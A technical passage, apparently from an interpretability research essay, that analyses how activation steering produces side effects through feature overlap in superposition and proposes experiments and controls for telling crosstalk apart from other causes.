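The target feature turns on at a push of about 0.7, a relative norm of 7 per cent. By a relative norm of 50 per cent, only about three of the other 99,900 absent features have also turned on. Doubling the push to 100 per cent multiplies the number of these false features by 25, and doubling it again to 200 per cent multiplies the number by almost 30. With a linear readout, each doubling of the push would only double the change in the readout.

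The curve starts flat partly because the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, so a push a quarter as long as the activation lengthens it by only 3 per cent. It then steepens because the threshold is far out in the tail of the bell curve. Without a push, an absent feature has to be 4.5 standard deviations above zero to cross the threshold, and at that distance a 3 per cent increase in length nearly doubles the number of features that cross. At α = 10 the threshold is only 3.2 standard deviations away, and at α = 20 only 2. Half of all random overlaps are negative, so even an enormous push turns on no more than about 50,000 features.

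At α = 10, a feature that overlaps the target by 0.047 gains 0.47 from the push, which is too little to activate its readout alone, but background interference makes up the difference on about 7 per cent of inputs. About 135 features have a positive overlap at least that large, so different texts will show different false features drawn largely from the same pool. Because the background varies between texts, an average over many texts rises smoothly with α, although each individual readout has a sharp corner.

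False features also start out weak. At α = 10 their average output is 0.06, compared with 0.3 for a normal active feature. At α = 20 the average is 0.13, and there are so many false features that their total output is roughly ten times the normal total for the 100 real ones.

In all the cases below, the number of false features stays nearly flat and then rises steeply as the push grows, but where the rise begins depends on guesses about the threshold and the number of active features. With a threshold of 0.8, the 77 false features at α = 10 become 15, and with 0.6 they become about 330. The value of 0.7 is at least reasonable, since the total number of errors without a push is lowest at about 0.67, and a threshold of 0.5 would give 69 false features without a push. The number of active features matters as much as the push. An activation with 200 active features has the same length as one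 with 100 active features and a push of 10, so it has about 77 false features without a push.

Random overlaps are the weakest assumption. Suppose instead that the target had fifty neighbours with overlaps of 0.32, the average for the nearest latents in the larger Gemma-2 dictionary. At α = 1, fewer than one of them would turn on. At α = 2.5, about 37 would, compared with an average of 0.7 among the other 99,900 features. In practice, crosstalk may therefore rise in two stages as α increases, with related features turning on soon after the target and far more unrelated ones turning on much later.

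Learned directions may also leave less room for error in other ways. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, and calculated how many features can be active before no thresholded linear readout is guaranteed to detect every feature. In all 40, that limit was 4 to 40 features lower than for a matrix of random directions with the same shape. The limit is a worst case, set by the most exposed feature and the least favourable values, so it doesn't measure how a typical feature fares.

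The example also assumes a separate threshold for each of 100,000 features, but the network doesn't have that many thresholds. A layer with 4,096 dimensions usually has only a few neurons per dimension, so features have to share them.

### Error correction over many layers

Whatever gets past one layer's thresholds becomes part of the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues studied networks that keep their features in superposition while computing through many layers. The features are either 0 or 1, and the networks combine them with logical operations. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

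If each reading can be wrong by ε, the result of this AND can be wrong by 2ε. The network then stores the result in superposition, which adds more interference, so the next layer starts with a larger error. In a simple design, the error can grow exponentially with depth. An error of 0.01 that doubles at each layer exceeds 0.3 after five layers.

A plain threshold does not solve this problem. It clears the errors from absent features, but the rescaling that follows multiplies the errors on active features, by 3.3 at each layer if the threshold is 0.7. Correction requires a function that is flat at both ends, and a pair of ReLUs can provide one:

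3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

This function is 0 for any reading below 1/3 and 1 for any reading above 2/3. In between, it rises three times as fast as its input.

The correction layer in their proof applies this rounding to several features at once. It assigns each feature to a small random set of neurons with random signs. Each neuron adds up the signed readings of its features and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. As long as the errors in the sum stay below 1/3, rounding removes them. The layer outputs a new encoding of the same features, with its own background interference but without the errors from earlier layers. With such a layer after every computing layer, a network of width d can carry out about d^1.5 logical operations at each step, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a very large number of steps.

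Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a different method to reach unlimited depth. They note that accumulating error had limited an earlier technique to a single layer. Their construction recovers the exact 0s and 1s and encodes them again, as Shi and colleagues explain, so no error builds up from layer to layer. The basic version allows at most two active features at a time.

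Rounding removes an intervention's crosstalk at the next correction layer, provided that every neuron stays within its margin. It does this for both active and absent features, which a ReLU threshold does not. If the crosstalk exceeds the margin, it changes the rounded value, so later layers receive a clean encoding of the wrong features and their own correction preserves the mistake. Rounding also caps the target feature, so pushing it to 20 times its normal value affects it little more than pushing it to 2 times. The extra strength mainly raises the risk of errors in other features.

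If a later layer computes the AND of every pair of features, one feature wrongly read as active produces 100 false conjunctions when 100 other features are active. Because many AND readouts share the same feature readings, errors are rare but occur in clusters, a pattern Li and colleagues find in their analysis. The average number of errors can therefore be high even when most inputs produce none.

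The margin has to cover background interference as well as crosstalk. The less margin a network has left on ordinary text, the smaller the push it can tolerate. The theory does not determine how much margin remains after training.

This argument needs evidence before it can be applied to language models. The guarantee holds for sufficiently wide networks, but the construction fails at the sizes in the example above. Each neuron would sum about 156 features, each with a typical error of 0.16, giving a total error of about 2, or six times the margin. With only 10 active features, the total error would still be about 1.1. The proof also assumes fewer active features than the cube root of the width (16 here), and Shi and colleagues describe the argument for deep networks as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. If language models do correct errors at these densities, they must use a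 more efficient method.

Rounding protects an active feature from crosstalk by discarding everything about its value except that it is present. A network that uses a feature's degree, such as how angry a passage is, therefore cannot round that feature to 0 or 1. It could still suppress small readings on absent features, but small shifts in active ones would get through. Hänni and colleagues list features with more than two values among the cases their theory leaves open.

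They also haven't proved that every network computing in superposition must correct its errors. They show that correction is enough and that a simple deep design can fail without it. Their own single-layer constructions compute shallow logic without a correction layer, and the important computations in a language model might also be short enough not to need one. The theory predicts that small changes to an activation should have little effect on later layers. Experimenters have found such activation plateaus in language models, though other mechanisms could produce them.

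Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also differ from these networks in that each layer adds its output to the activation instead of replacing it. The pushed vector therefore stays in the activation unless a later layer adds its opposite. Every later layer applies its own thresholds to it, so a push too small to turn on a feature at one layer may be large enough at another.

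### Normalisation shrinks everything else

A transformer layer usually rescales an activation to a standard length before reading it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its length and then applies fixed weights. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the components. A push makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it.

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and has relative norm r, the total length grows by a factor of √(1 + r²). After normalisation, the contribution of every other feature shrinks by

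1/√(1 + r²)

The loss is 0.1 per cent at r = 0.05, 11 per cent at r = 0.5, 29 per cent at r = 1 and 55 per cent at r = 2. The formula does not include the cosine between a feature and the pushed direction, so a feature at right angles to the push loses as much as any other. A network with fewer features than dimensions and no superposition would show the same loss. Shrinkage is therefore an off-target effect but not crosstalk, and a random vector of the same length produces the same amount.

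Without normalisation, this effect is absent. One of Hänni and colleagues' constructions requires activations of equal length, so they add a long random vector, nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, to the short ones. This barely changes the readings.

For small pushes, crosstalk grows in proportion to the relative norm, while shrinkage grows with its square. In the example with 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, crosstalk affects a typical active feature more than shrinkage does until the relative norm reaches about one third, after which shrinkage has the larger effect.

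Normalisation also changes the dose-response calculation. The readings of unrelated absent features depend only on the length of the activation, which normalisation holds at 10. The expected number of false features therefore stays at 0.4 however strong the push, instead of climbing to 2,250. But a strong push now hides features that the text did contain. The number of active features that drop below the 0.7 threshold rises from 3 in 100 without a push to 4, 11, 48 and 95 at pushes of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20, so the curve is still flat at first and then steep.

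Related features can still turn on falsely with normalisation, which limits the reading that a push of any length can give another feature to the overlap times the standard length. With a standard length of 10 and a threshold of 0.7, any feature that overlaps the target by more than 0.07 will cross the threshold if the push is long enough. Few or none of 100,000 random directions overlap the target that much, but all fifty neighbours do, with overlaps of 0.32. At α = 2.5, about 35 of these neighbours would turn on with normalisation, compared with 37 without it.

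Ablation, by contrast, shortens the activation. Removing one of 100 equally active features shortens it by about half a per cent, and normalisation then enlarges all the others by the same amount. A push that points partly against the activation can also shorten it, so whether the other features grow or shrink depends on the push's direction as well as its length.

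## What a steering experiment should show if crosstalk is the cause

The formulas so far describe shifts in internal readings, but steering experiments usually measure outputs, such as the probability of a word or a score for the finished text. Behaviours differ in how strongly they respond to the same shift, so raw side effects cannot be compared directly with overlaps. Suppose the score for behaviour j changes by sⱼ for every unit its reading moves. A push of length α along feature i then changes the score by sⱼαcᵢⱼ, and an equally long push along feature j changes it by sⱼα. Dividing the first change by the second gives the overlap, cᵢⱼ.

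We can call this ratio the relative side effect. If steering towards anger changes politeness scores by 0.1 points, and steering equally far towards politeness changes them by 1 point, the relative side effect is 0.1. The ratio does not depend on how much steering towards anger changes anger itself.

The table lists what overlap should produce. Its numbers assume 100 active features among 100,000, in 4,096 dimensions.

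| Expectation | Size | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects rise with cosine | Relative side effect equals the overlap (slope of 1 through zero) | Pairs unrelated in meaning | No slope among unrelated pairs, or large effects at cosines near zero |
| Sign follows the cosine | Random overlaps raise half the other readings and lower half | The same push reversed | Both pushes move active features the same way |
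| Symmetry | Same relative side effect from i to j as from j to i | Pushes of equal length | Reliable opposite signs (against tied readouts only) |
| Random directions disturb as much | Feature pushes have 0.98 times the typical effect of random ones | Many random directions of equal length | Feature pushes disturb unrelated features far more or far less |
| Proportional to relative norm | Doubling a small push doubles the shift in active features | Several small strengths, both signs | Doubling the push quadruples the shift |
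| Flat, then steep | Without normalisation, 3 false features at a relative norm of 50% and 77 at 100% | Related features, which should turn on sooner | Absent, unrelated features respond to the weakest pushes |
| Ablation is quieter than strong amplification | Ablating an active feature has one fifth the effect of a push at 50% | Amplification as short as the ablation | Ablation at one layer disturbs more than an equally short push |
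| Active features move first | Full shift if present, almost none if absent | The same readout on texts with and without the feature | Both move equally under a small push |
| Wider models show less | Four times the width halves the relative side effect | The same behaviours in one model family | No fall among unrelated pairs |

Some of these outcomes would be only weak evidence for crosstalk. Ablation changes the activations less than strong amplification does, so it would have smaller side effects under almost any explanation. Side effects that stay flat at first and then rise steeply could also occur because the text breaks down past a certain steering strength.

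The slope against cosine can't by itself establish crosstalk, because cosine can also reflect similarity in meaning. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) estimated directions for 32 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, and found that the cosines between them closely matched the correlations between people's ratings on the same scales. To separate crosstalk from shared meaning, an experimenter would need to test pairs of features whose directions overlap but whose meanings are unrelated.

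Comparing models of different widths can help separate crosstalk from related meaning, because incidental overlaps shrink as 1/√m with width m, while overlaps that come from related meanings need not. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 dimensions and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192, so the typical relative side effect between unrelated features should be 39 per cent smaller in the larger model. Kozlowski and Boutyline found much smaller raw side effects in the 70B model, but the raw comparison is misleading because that model also responded more weakly to direct steering. Rare features may be an exception, because their overlaps can stay large as the network widens in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues.

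### A slope that arithmetic guarantees

One version of the slope test succeeds in any network. If an experimenter adds αwᵢ to an activation and reads along wⱼ at the same layer, the reading changes by exactly α times the cosine of the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ, for any two vectors.

For example, suppose a network has three features on three perpendicular axes, but an experimenter badly estimates two feature directions and places them 60° apart. The formula predicts a shift of 0.5α, and the experimenter measures 0.5α, even though the true features do not overlap. So a perfect straight line at the layer of injection is not evidence of superposition.

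Measuring at a later layer removes only part of the problem, because the pushed vector is still in the activation and its overlap with wⱼ still contributes to the reading. The experimenter can subtract the pushed vector from the later activation and read only what the layers in between added in response. The experimenter can also push and measure at different tokens. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered only the tokens of the word that the model was rating and measured the probability of the next word at the end of the prompt, so the effect could reach that point only through the model's computation.

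The collateral damage measure of Nguyen and colleagues is also a calculation at the layer where the steering vector is added. They support it by showing that its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on six benchmarks for a Qwen2.5 model. But stronger steering would raise the measure and lower accuracy however the features were arranged, so this correlation does not test whether their arrangement causes the damage.

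Even a slope in the model's output does not establish superposition, because related features may have overlapping directions in a network that has more dimensions than it needs.

### Why one pair of features is not enough

Two unrelated features in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.015. If direct steering raises a behaviour's score by one point, an equally long push along an unrelated feature should change that score by about 0.015 points. Ong and colleagues scored behaviours from 1 to 4 and could not detect side effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points. Even a push strong enough to move a behaviour from 1 to 4 would typically produce a side effect of less than 0.05 points.

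The error falls only with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting an effect of 0.015 would take about fifty times as many prompts, or roughly 5,000 for each pair instead of 96.

Pooling many pairs is far more efficient. Their detection limit corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.05 points per pair. If the errors were independent and the cosines known exactly, about 100 unrelated pairs would put the slope of effect against cosine three standard errors above zero. The slope is efficient because the cosine predicts both the sign and the size of each effect.

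Without the cosines, the experimenter has to use squared effects, because positive and negative effects cancel in an average. Squared measurement errors do not cancel, so it is better to measure each effect once in each half of the data, multiply the two measurements, and average the products. Reaching three standard errors this way takes around 4,000 pairs, a little more than the 3,432 that Ong and colleagues tested in each of their Gemma models. Both figures are optimistic, because scores from the same text share some of their errors.

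### Random directions of equal length

The best control for distinguishing crosstalk from other causes is a random vector of the same length as the feature push. If overlaps are incidental, the random vector should disturb other features about as much as the feature push does, because both typically overlap an unrelated feature by about 1/√m.

How close the match should be depends on the packing ratio. For evenly spread directions, the typical effect of a feature push on other features, divided by that of a random push, is about

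√(1 − m/N)

With twice as many features as dimensions, this is 0.71. If the network's features were perpendicular, a push in a random direction would disturb every feature a little, but a push along one feature's direction would disturb only that feature.

A ratio far above 1 means most of the side effects come from something other than incidental overlap, such as related features that lie close together or consequences of the target itself. The incidental part can then be estimated from the random pushes. If side effects have a typical size of 0.2 points for feature pushes and 0.02 for random ones, incidental overlap accounts for about 1 per cent of the total squared effect. Shi and colleagues describe a similar subtraction in a study of clinical recordings, which compared changes in target and off-target concepts, then subtracted the difference that random interventions would produce.

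A steering experiment needs several random directions for comparison. Any one of them overlaps some features positively and others negatively, and at high strengths it can change behaviour noticeably. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Testing 20 random directions gives the typical size of the effect on one behaviour to within about 16 per cent, and testing 200 gives it to within 5 per cent.

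The control also depends on how the random directions are chosen. If the model's features occupied only 1,024 of its 4,096 dimensions, they would typically overlap each other by 0.031, but a vector drawn from the whole space would typically overlap them by 0.016, so the control would underestimate incidental crosstalk by half. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, address this by averaging 30 differences between the activations of randomly paired texts. The resulting directions vary in the same way as real activations but represent no particular concept. But they may contain parts of real features, so it is safer to use both kinds of random direction.

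A control can also be too strict for this purpose. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with random directions matched on length, directions estimated from shuffled labels, and directions matched on how much they disturb the output on unrelated prompts. Matching on disturbance is a good way to show that the intended effect is specific to the steering vector, but it cannot measure crosstalk because it makes the side effects equal in advance.

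### Other causes of side effects

Some concepts are linked in meaning, and some behaviours are consequences of others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of toxic text, which usually has negative sentiment. Changing one concept or behaviour in such a pair should change the other, even if their directions are perpendicular. These side effects should be larger for pairs that people judge to be more closely related, need not be symmetric, and should be largely absent after a push in a random direction.

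Such links can also come from training documents. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained a model on invented documents about a character who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the model towards the duck style made it discourage friendships in up to 70 per cent of its responses. It still did so in up to 60 per cent when they removed the direction for discouraging friendships from the steering vector. The same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

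Removing a direction is a useful control, but it is only as good as the estimate of that direction. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, removing it typically leaves 36 per cent of the overlap. Hahm and colleagues' comparison with the untrained model is therefore important.

The steering vector may be a poor estimate of the feature's true direction. If its cosine with that direction is 0.8, it also has a perpendicular component 0.6 times its length. If that component is random, it overlaps an unrelated feature in 4,096 dimensions by only about 0.009. If it lies along one other feature, that feature moves three quarters as far as the target. Steering vectors made by averaging activations over text are prone to this second kind of error.

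*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) separated estimation error from overlap in artificial data with a known feature direction. A signal-to-noise measure that predicts how well steering works in real models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the estimated direction, but almost no correlation with the largest overlap between features. A steering vector can therefore be poor even in a network with little overlap. Estimation error could also be mistaken for superposition, because even with perfectly perpendicular features, a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its target feature would disturb the others 60 per cent as much as a random vector does.

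Side effects from a bad estimate of the feature direction should change when the experimenter re-estimates it from different text. If ten estimates each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and their errors are independent, their average has a cosine of 0.97. Averaging does not remove a confound that all ten sets of text share.

When a push is at right angles to the activation, normalisation shrinks the other features equally whether the push is forward or backward, whereas crosstalk on active features changes sign when the push is reversed. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same normalisation effect for a single oversized component. Amplifying that component suppresses the rest of the activation, and erasing it removes that suppression.

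Rotating the activation towards a direction, instead of adding a vector, keeps its length constant but does not prevent the shrinkage. *Angular Steering* (2025) points out that addition followed by normalisation is a rotation. A 30° rotation multiplies the original activation by 0.87, the same factor as a perpendicular push with a relative norm of 0.58 after normalisation. The experimenter can remove the effect by making later layers divide by the activation's length without the push.

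Finally, a strong push may take the activation outside its range in training, where the network's behaviour is hard to predict. Steering is often this strong. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), the calibrated vectors were much longer than natural changes in the activations. In a Qwen model, a steering vector for a different task had about as much effect as the intended vector of the same length. Shi and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which erasing concepts left 45 to 100 per cent of the modified activations outside the normal range of lengths.

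This kind of damage should affect many unrelated behaviours at once, whether the push is positive or negative, and make the text less coherent. It should disappear when the push stays within the target feature's natural range. The safest way to test for crosstalk is therefore to check the predictions for small pushes.

### A design that separates the causes

One experiment can combine these controls. It needs about 50 behaviours with directions that reliably steer them, in two models of the same family but different widths. Before any steering, people rate how closely each pair of behaviours is related, so that researchers can analyse unrelated pairs separately.

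For each behaviour, the experimenter compares four vectors of equal length: the estimated direction, the same direction with its overlaps with the other 49 behaviours' directions removed, a second estimate from different text, and a random vector. In 4,096 dimensions, removing the overlaps with 49 unrelated directions and restoring the length reduces the push along the target by only 0.6 per cent. The reduction is larger when the directions are related, so the analysis has to compare pushes that have the same effect on the target.

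The experiment adds and subtracts each vector at five strengths, from 5 to 100 per cent of the activation's length. With 96 prompts, this requires 192,000 texts per model, 50 per cent more than Ong and colleagues generated. The prompts should already contain some of each measured behaviour, because thresholds could hide small shifts in absent features.

| Cause | Random push | Reversed push | Overlap removed | Second estimate |
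|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental overlap | Same typical size | Changes sign | Disappears | Persists |
| Overlap between related features | Much smaller | Changes sign | Disappears | Persists |
| Consequence of the target | Much smaller | Usually changes sign | Persists | Persists |
| Another feature in the estimate | Much smaller | Changes sign | Disappears | Changes |
| Normalisation | Same size | Keeps its sign | Persists | Persists |
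| Activation out of range | Similar or smaller | Often keeps its sign | Persists | Persists |

Half the difference between the effects of forward and reversed pushes gives the part that changes sign with the push, and half their sum gives the part that does not. Normalisation and out-of-range activations produce similar patterns, so the experiment should repeat some of the strong pushes with the normalisation divisor fixed at its original value. This should remove only the losses due to normalisation. The comparison between widths is a second check on incidental overlap, which should be the only part that reliably shrinks as 1/√m.

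This design changes the vector but not the model's own overlaps, which an experimenter can change in a small network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes networks trained with one class's direction kept perpendicular to all the others. Attacks that exploited overlaps among the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

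## Small networks whose overlaps can be read from the weights

In a small network trained on artificial data, researchers choose the features and can read each feature's direction from a weight matrix. This lets them calculate the overlaps exactly, without the estimation errors that complicate steering experiments. They can then measure how large the overlaps become during training and how much an overlap changes what the network does.

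### How large trained overlaps are

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) trains the ReLU toy network on 100 features in 20 dimensions, with an activation probability of 0.02. The network has to copy each feature's value to the output, so ideally each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to every other feature with a weight of 0. Squeezing the features through 20 dimensions produces the matrix WᵀW instead. Each off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two feature directions multiplied by their lengths. The paper calls these entries interference weights because they exist only as a result of superposition and do not help with the task.

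If the directions are evenly spread, the typical overlap in this network should be 0.20, and a push of length α should produce an off-target total of 4α². Olah and colleagues plotted the weights as a histogram but did not report their spread. They also stopped training early because the resulting weights looked more like those of a real language model. Stopping early may have left the directions with length less than one, which would shrink the off-diagonal entries, so the histogram is not a precise test.

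Image classifiers with the same number of directions and dimensions provide a better one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. Each class's direction is its row of weights in the output layer. The researchers measured the average overlap between classes, ignoring sign. The predictions below assume that overlaps follow a bell curve, which makes this average about 80 per cent of the typical (root-mean-square) overlap used so far.

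| Classes | Dimensions | Predicted, evenly spread | Predicted, random | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

With 100 classes, the measurements match the prediction for evenly spread directions to two decimal places. With 200 classes, they are somewhat higher than predicted. Training brings the total squared overlap close to the minimum that geometry allows. However, when 100 classes had 100 dimensions, the average overlap was still 0.06, although every pair could have been perpendicular.

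### Which features overlap

Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network from a different random seed and compared its weights with those of the first. The weights from each feature to itself were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. In fully trained networks, the interference weights had more structure but still differed from one network to the other. So if crosstalk between unrelated features comes from incidental overlap, retraining the network should move it to different pairs of features.

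Correlations between features make the arrangement more repeatable. Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers with seven classes in two dimensions. An input change that fooled one network also fooled another 5 per cent of the time when the inputs were independent, and 98 per cent when a cyclic pattern of correlations linked all the classes. In the image classifiers with 100 classes and 20 dimensions, the overlaps had a correlation of 0.89 between networks with different seeds, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie closer together. The overlaps can therefore be the size expected for evenly spread directions and still reflect similarities between the classes.

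Stevinson and colleagues expected features that often occur together to avoid overlapping, and found that pairs of such features became perpendicular. In an independent reproduction, this happened only when the network had spare dimensions. With too few dimensions, the two features in each pair merged onto nearly the same direction, so changing one would change the other almost as much.

Features that never occur together can overlap even more freely. In another of Olah and colleagues' networks, the features were split into two sets of 100, and each input contained two features from the same set. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. As with marine biology and algebra, ordinary inputs never expose these overlaps, but pushing along one feature's direction could.

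### A ceiling on overlaps

Olah and colleagues also trained networks to convergence on equally important features, following an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues stored 400 features in 30 dimensions. At an activation probability of 0.25, the features formed pentagons, with overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81. At a probability of 0.001, the features formed no clean geometry, but no overlap exceeded a certain positive value.

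Random directions would not have such a ceiling. Among the 79,800 pairs of 400 random directions in 30 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.68, nearly four times the typical value. Overlaps would become gradually rarer as they approached that maximum.

The loss that Elhage and colleagues derived for inputs with one active feature may explain this. With 400 features, each active with probability 0.001, about 80 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. On such an input, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, but some positive overlaps usually have to remain. The squared length of the sum of N directions cannot be negative, so their average overlap is at least −1/(N − 1).

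Once a positive overlap is small enough for the threshold to hide it, shrinking it further does not reduce the loss. The threshold also reduces true readings, so lowering it reduces the loss, but only if the largest overlaps shrink enough to stay hidden. Together, these effects could push many overlaps down to a shared maximum.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that a structured set of directions can have a smaller maximum overlap than a random set. For a large enough number of dimensions m, the paper constructs m³ directions with no overlap larger than a constant times 1/√m. The maximum overlap in a random set is larger by a factor of about √(log m). The paper's network uses a power function instead of a ReLU and has no bias, and the proof does not show that training would find this arrangement.

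With a ceiling, no unrelated feature would be much more exposed to a push than the rest, so a moderate push would turn on fewer of them than in the earlier dose-response calculation. But if the threshold is only just high enough to suppress the false readings that a feature produces at its highest natural value, pushing the feature beyond that value would turn on many of its neighbours at almost the same push strength. Side effects would then rise more abruptly than with random directions.

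### When an overlap reaches the output

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a small one-layer transformer with 256-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The Anthropic team replaced the layer's neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a block's output from its input. They then multiplied the weight matrices together to find the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the units it feeds into. This turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million "virtual weights".

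The virtual weight from an input token to a possible next token is the dot product of the vector the input token adds to the activation and the vector that reads out the next token's score. This is vⱼ·wᵢ from the linear prediction, except that neither vector has to have length one. Since the tokens are known, this weight does not depend on how well the transcoder identified features.

The researchers estimated how much removing each virtual weight would change the model's output probabilities on ordinary text. For the weights from the token "IN" to all next tokens, the median weight was about a third of the largest, but the median effect of removing one was 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect.

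The largest weight from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. In ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, "E" follows "IN", but this weight raises the score of "utions". Its effect on the output is about 1,000 times smaller than those of the most influential weights from "IN", and it increases the model's loss.

A formula in the paper explains how so large a weight can have so little effect. For a weight w from one token to another, the effect is

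½w² × the average of s²q(1 − q)

Here s is 1 when the first token is present and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability that the model assigns to the second token. The product q(1 − q) is 0.09 when q is 0.1, and about 9,000 times smaller when q is 0.00001. The step that converts scores into probabilities therefore works like a soft threshold, so crosstalk barely changes the probabilities of tokens that the context already makes implausible.

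An intervention can remove that protection. Raising an implausible token's score by 1 might increase its probability from 0.001 per cent to 0.003 per cent, but the same change would take a strong candidate from 30 per cent to 54 per cent. Adding the "IN" direction after "instit", where "utions" is a natural continuation, could therefore visibly change the probability of "utions" through a weight that hardly matters on ordinary text. Tests for crosstalk should include prompts where the off-target behaviour is already plausible.

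Turner and colleagues next removed the virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent of them raised the loss by 0.01 nats from its original 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its effect. Some large weights are still useful, such as the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text, which lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

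In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. These figures come from removing one weight at a time, which can miss interactions between weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested joint removal in a toy network that Olah and colleagues had designed so that useful and interfering weights overlap in size. Removing interfering weights together reduced the loss below that of the complete network.

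Overlap and realised effect can move in opposite directions during training. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. The total squared overlap between latents rose during training, while the interference between latents that were active together fell from its peak. The latent directions are estimates, but the result fits the one-layer transformer, since training on ordinary text does little to remove overlaps between features that are seldom active together in that text.

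### Predicting which changes fool a classifier

Adversarial attacks make small changes to an input that change a classifier's answer but not the correct answer. They test the geometry because an attacker, like an experimenter who steers a model, can combine features in ways that never occurred in training.

In their simplest experiment, Stevinson and colleagues gave a linear network evidence for several classes and trained it to name the class with the most. All the evidence had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Evidence for class i moves the activation along wᵢ. If s is the correct class and t is the class that the attacker wants, one unit of this evidence raises the score of t relative to s by

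wᵢ·(wₜ − wₛ)

For vectors of length one, this is the difference between two overlaps, and the most efficient attack changes each piece of evidence in proportion to that difference. If the directions were perpendicular, only evidence for s and t would matter, so an attacker could fool the network only by changing which class really had the most evidence. When the directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

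A search algorithm found attacks whose average cosine with the predicted attack was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, the average was zero. In the independent reproduction, the average was 1.00 in all three cases, probably because the search continued after the network's first mistake.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The search follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the predicted attack, whether or not the directions overlap. In the reproduction, attacks matched the prediction even when every class had its own dimension, although those attacks failed. A cosine of zero is also too low a baseline, because random changes that fooled the network in the reproduction had average cosines with the prediction of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21.

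Attack success is a better test of overlap. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. In the reproduction's five-dimensional networks, accuracy under attack fell from 97 per cent with five classes to 30 per cent with 20. Overlap may not explain all of that fall, because the top two classes out of 20 will usually be closer together than the top two out of five. But attacks also succeeded more often between classes with stronger interference, which better matches what the geometry predicts for individual pairs.

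Stevinson and colleagues also tested the predictions in the image classifiers, which have many nonlinear layers between the input and the class directions. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict the effect on every class except the correct one and the one the network wrongly chose. With ten classes in two dimensions, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.89. An attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also pushed it towards "ship" and away from "horse", as predicted.

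With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Much of that drop may come from the geometry. The average overlap was 0.12, close to the 1/9 expected of ten directions that point equally far away from one another. If the overlaps were exactly equal, the predicted effect on every remaining class would be zero, so the predictions would have no variation to correlate with the measured effects.

### When the pushed direction is an estimate

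In artificial superposition, Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise measure tracked the accuracy of an estimated feature direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) but not the largest overlap. Each activation had 512 to 5,120 dimensions and contained a target feature and 20 to 120 active background features. The researchers set a target for the largest overlap, from 0.04 to 0.24, and estimated the target feature's direction as a difference of means over 400 pairs of activations. Across 6,000 runs, the measure also had a correlation of −0.33 with the number of active features.

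A short calculation accounts for this pattern. Suppose the target's average value differs by Δ between two groups of n activations, each with k active background features of size about a. Subtracting the group averages leaves a vector of length Δ along the true direction, plus some background that has not averaged out. If the background features are independent, the leftover background has a length of about a√(2k/n), and the estimate's cosine with the true direction is about

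Δ / √(Δ² + 2ka²/n)

In these experiments, a was about 3.5 and Δ ranged from 0.2 to 1.8. With 80 active features, the leftover background has a length of about 2.2, so the cosine is between 0.09 and 0.63.

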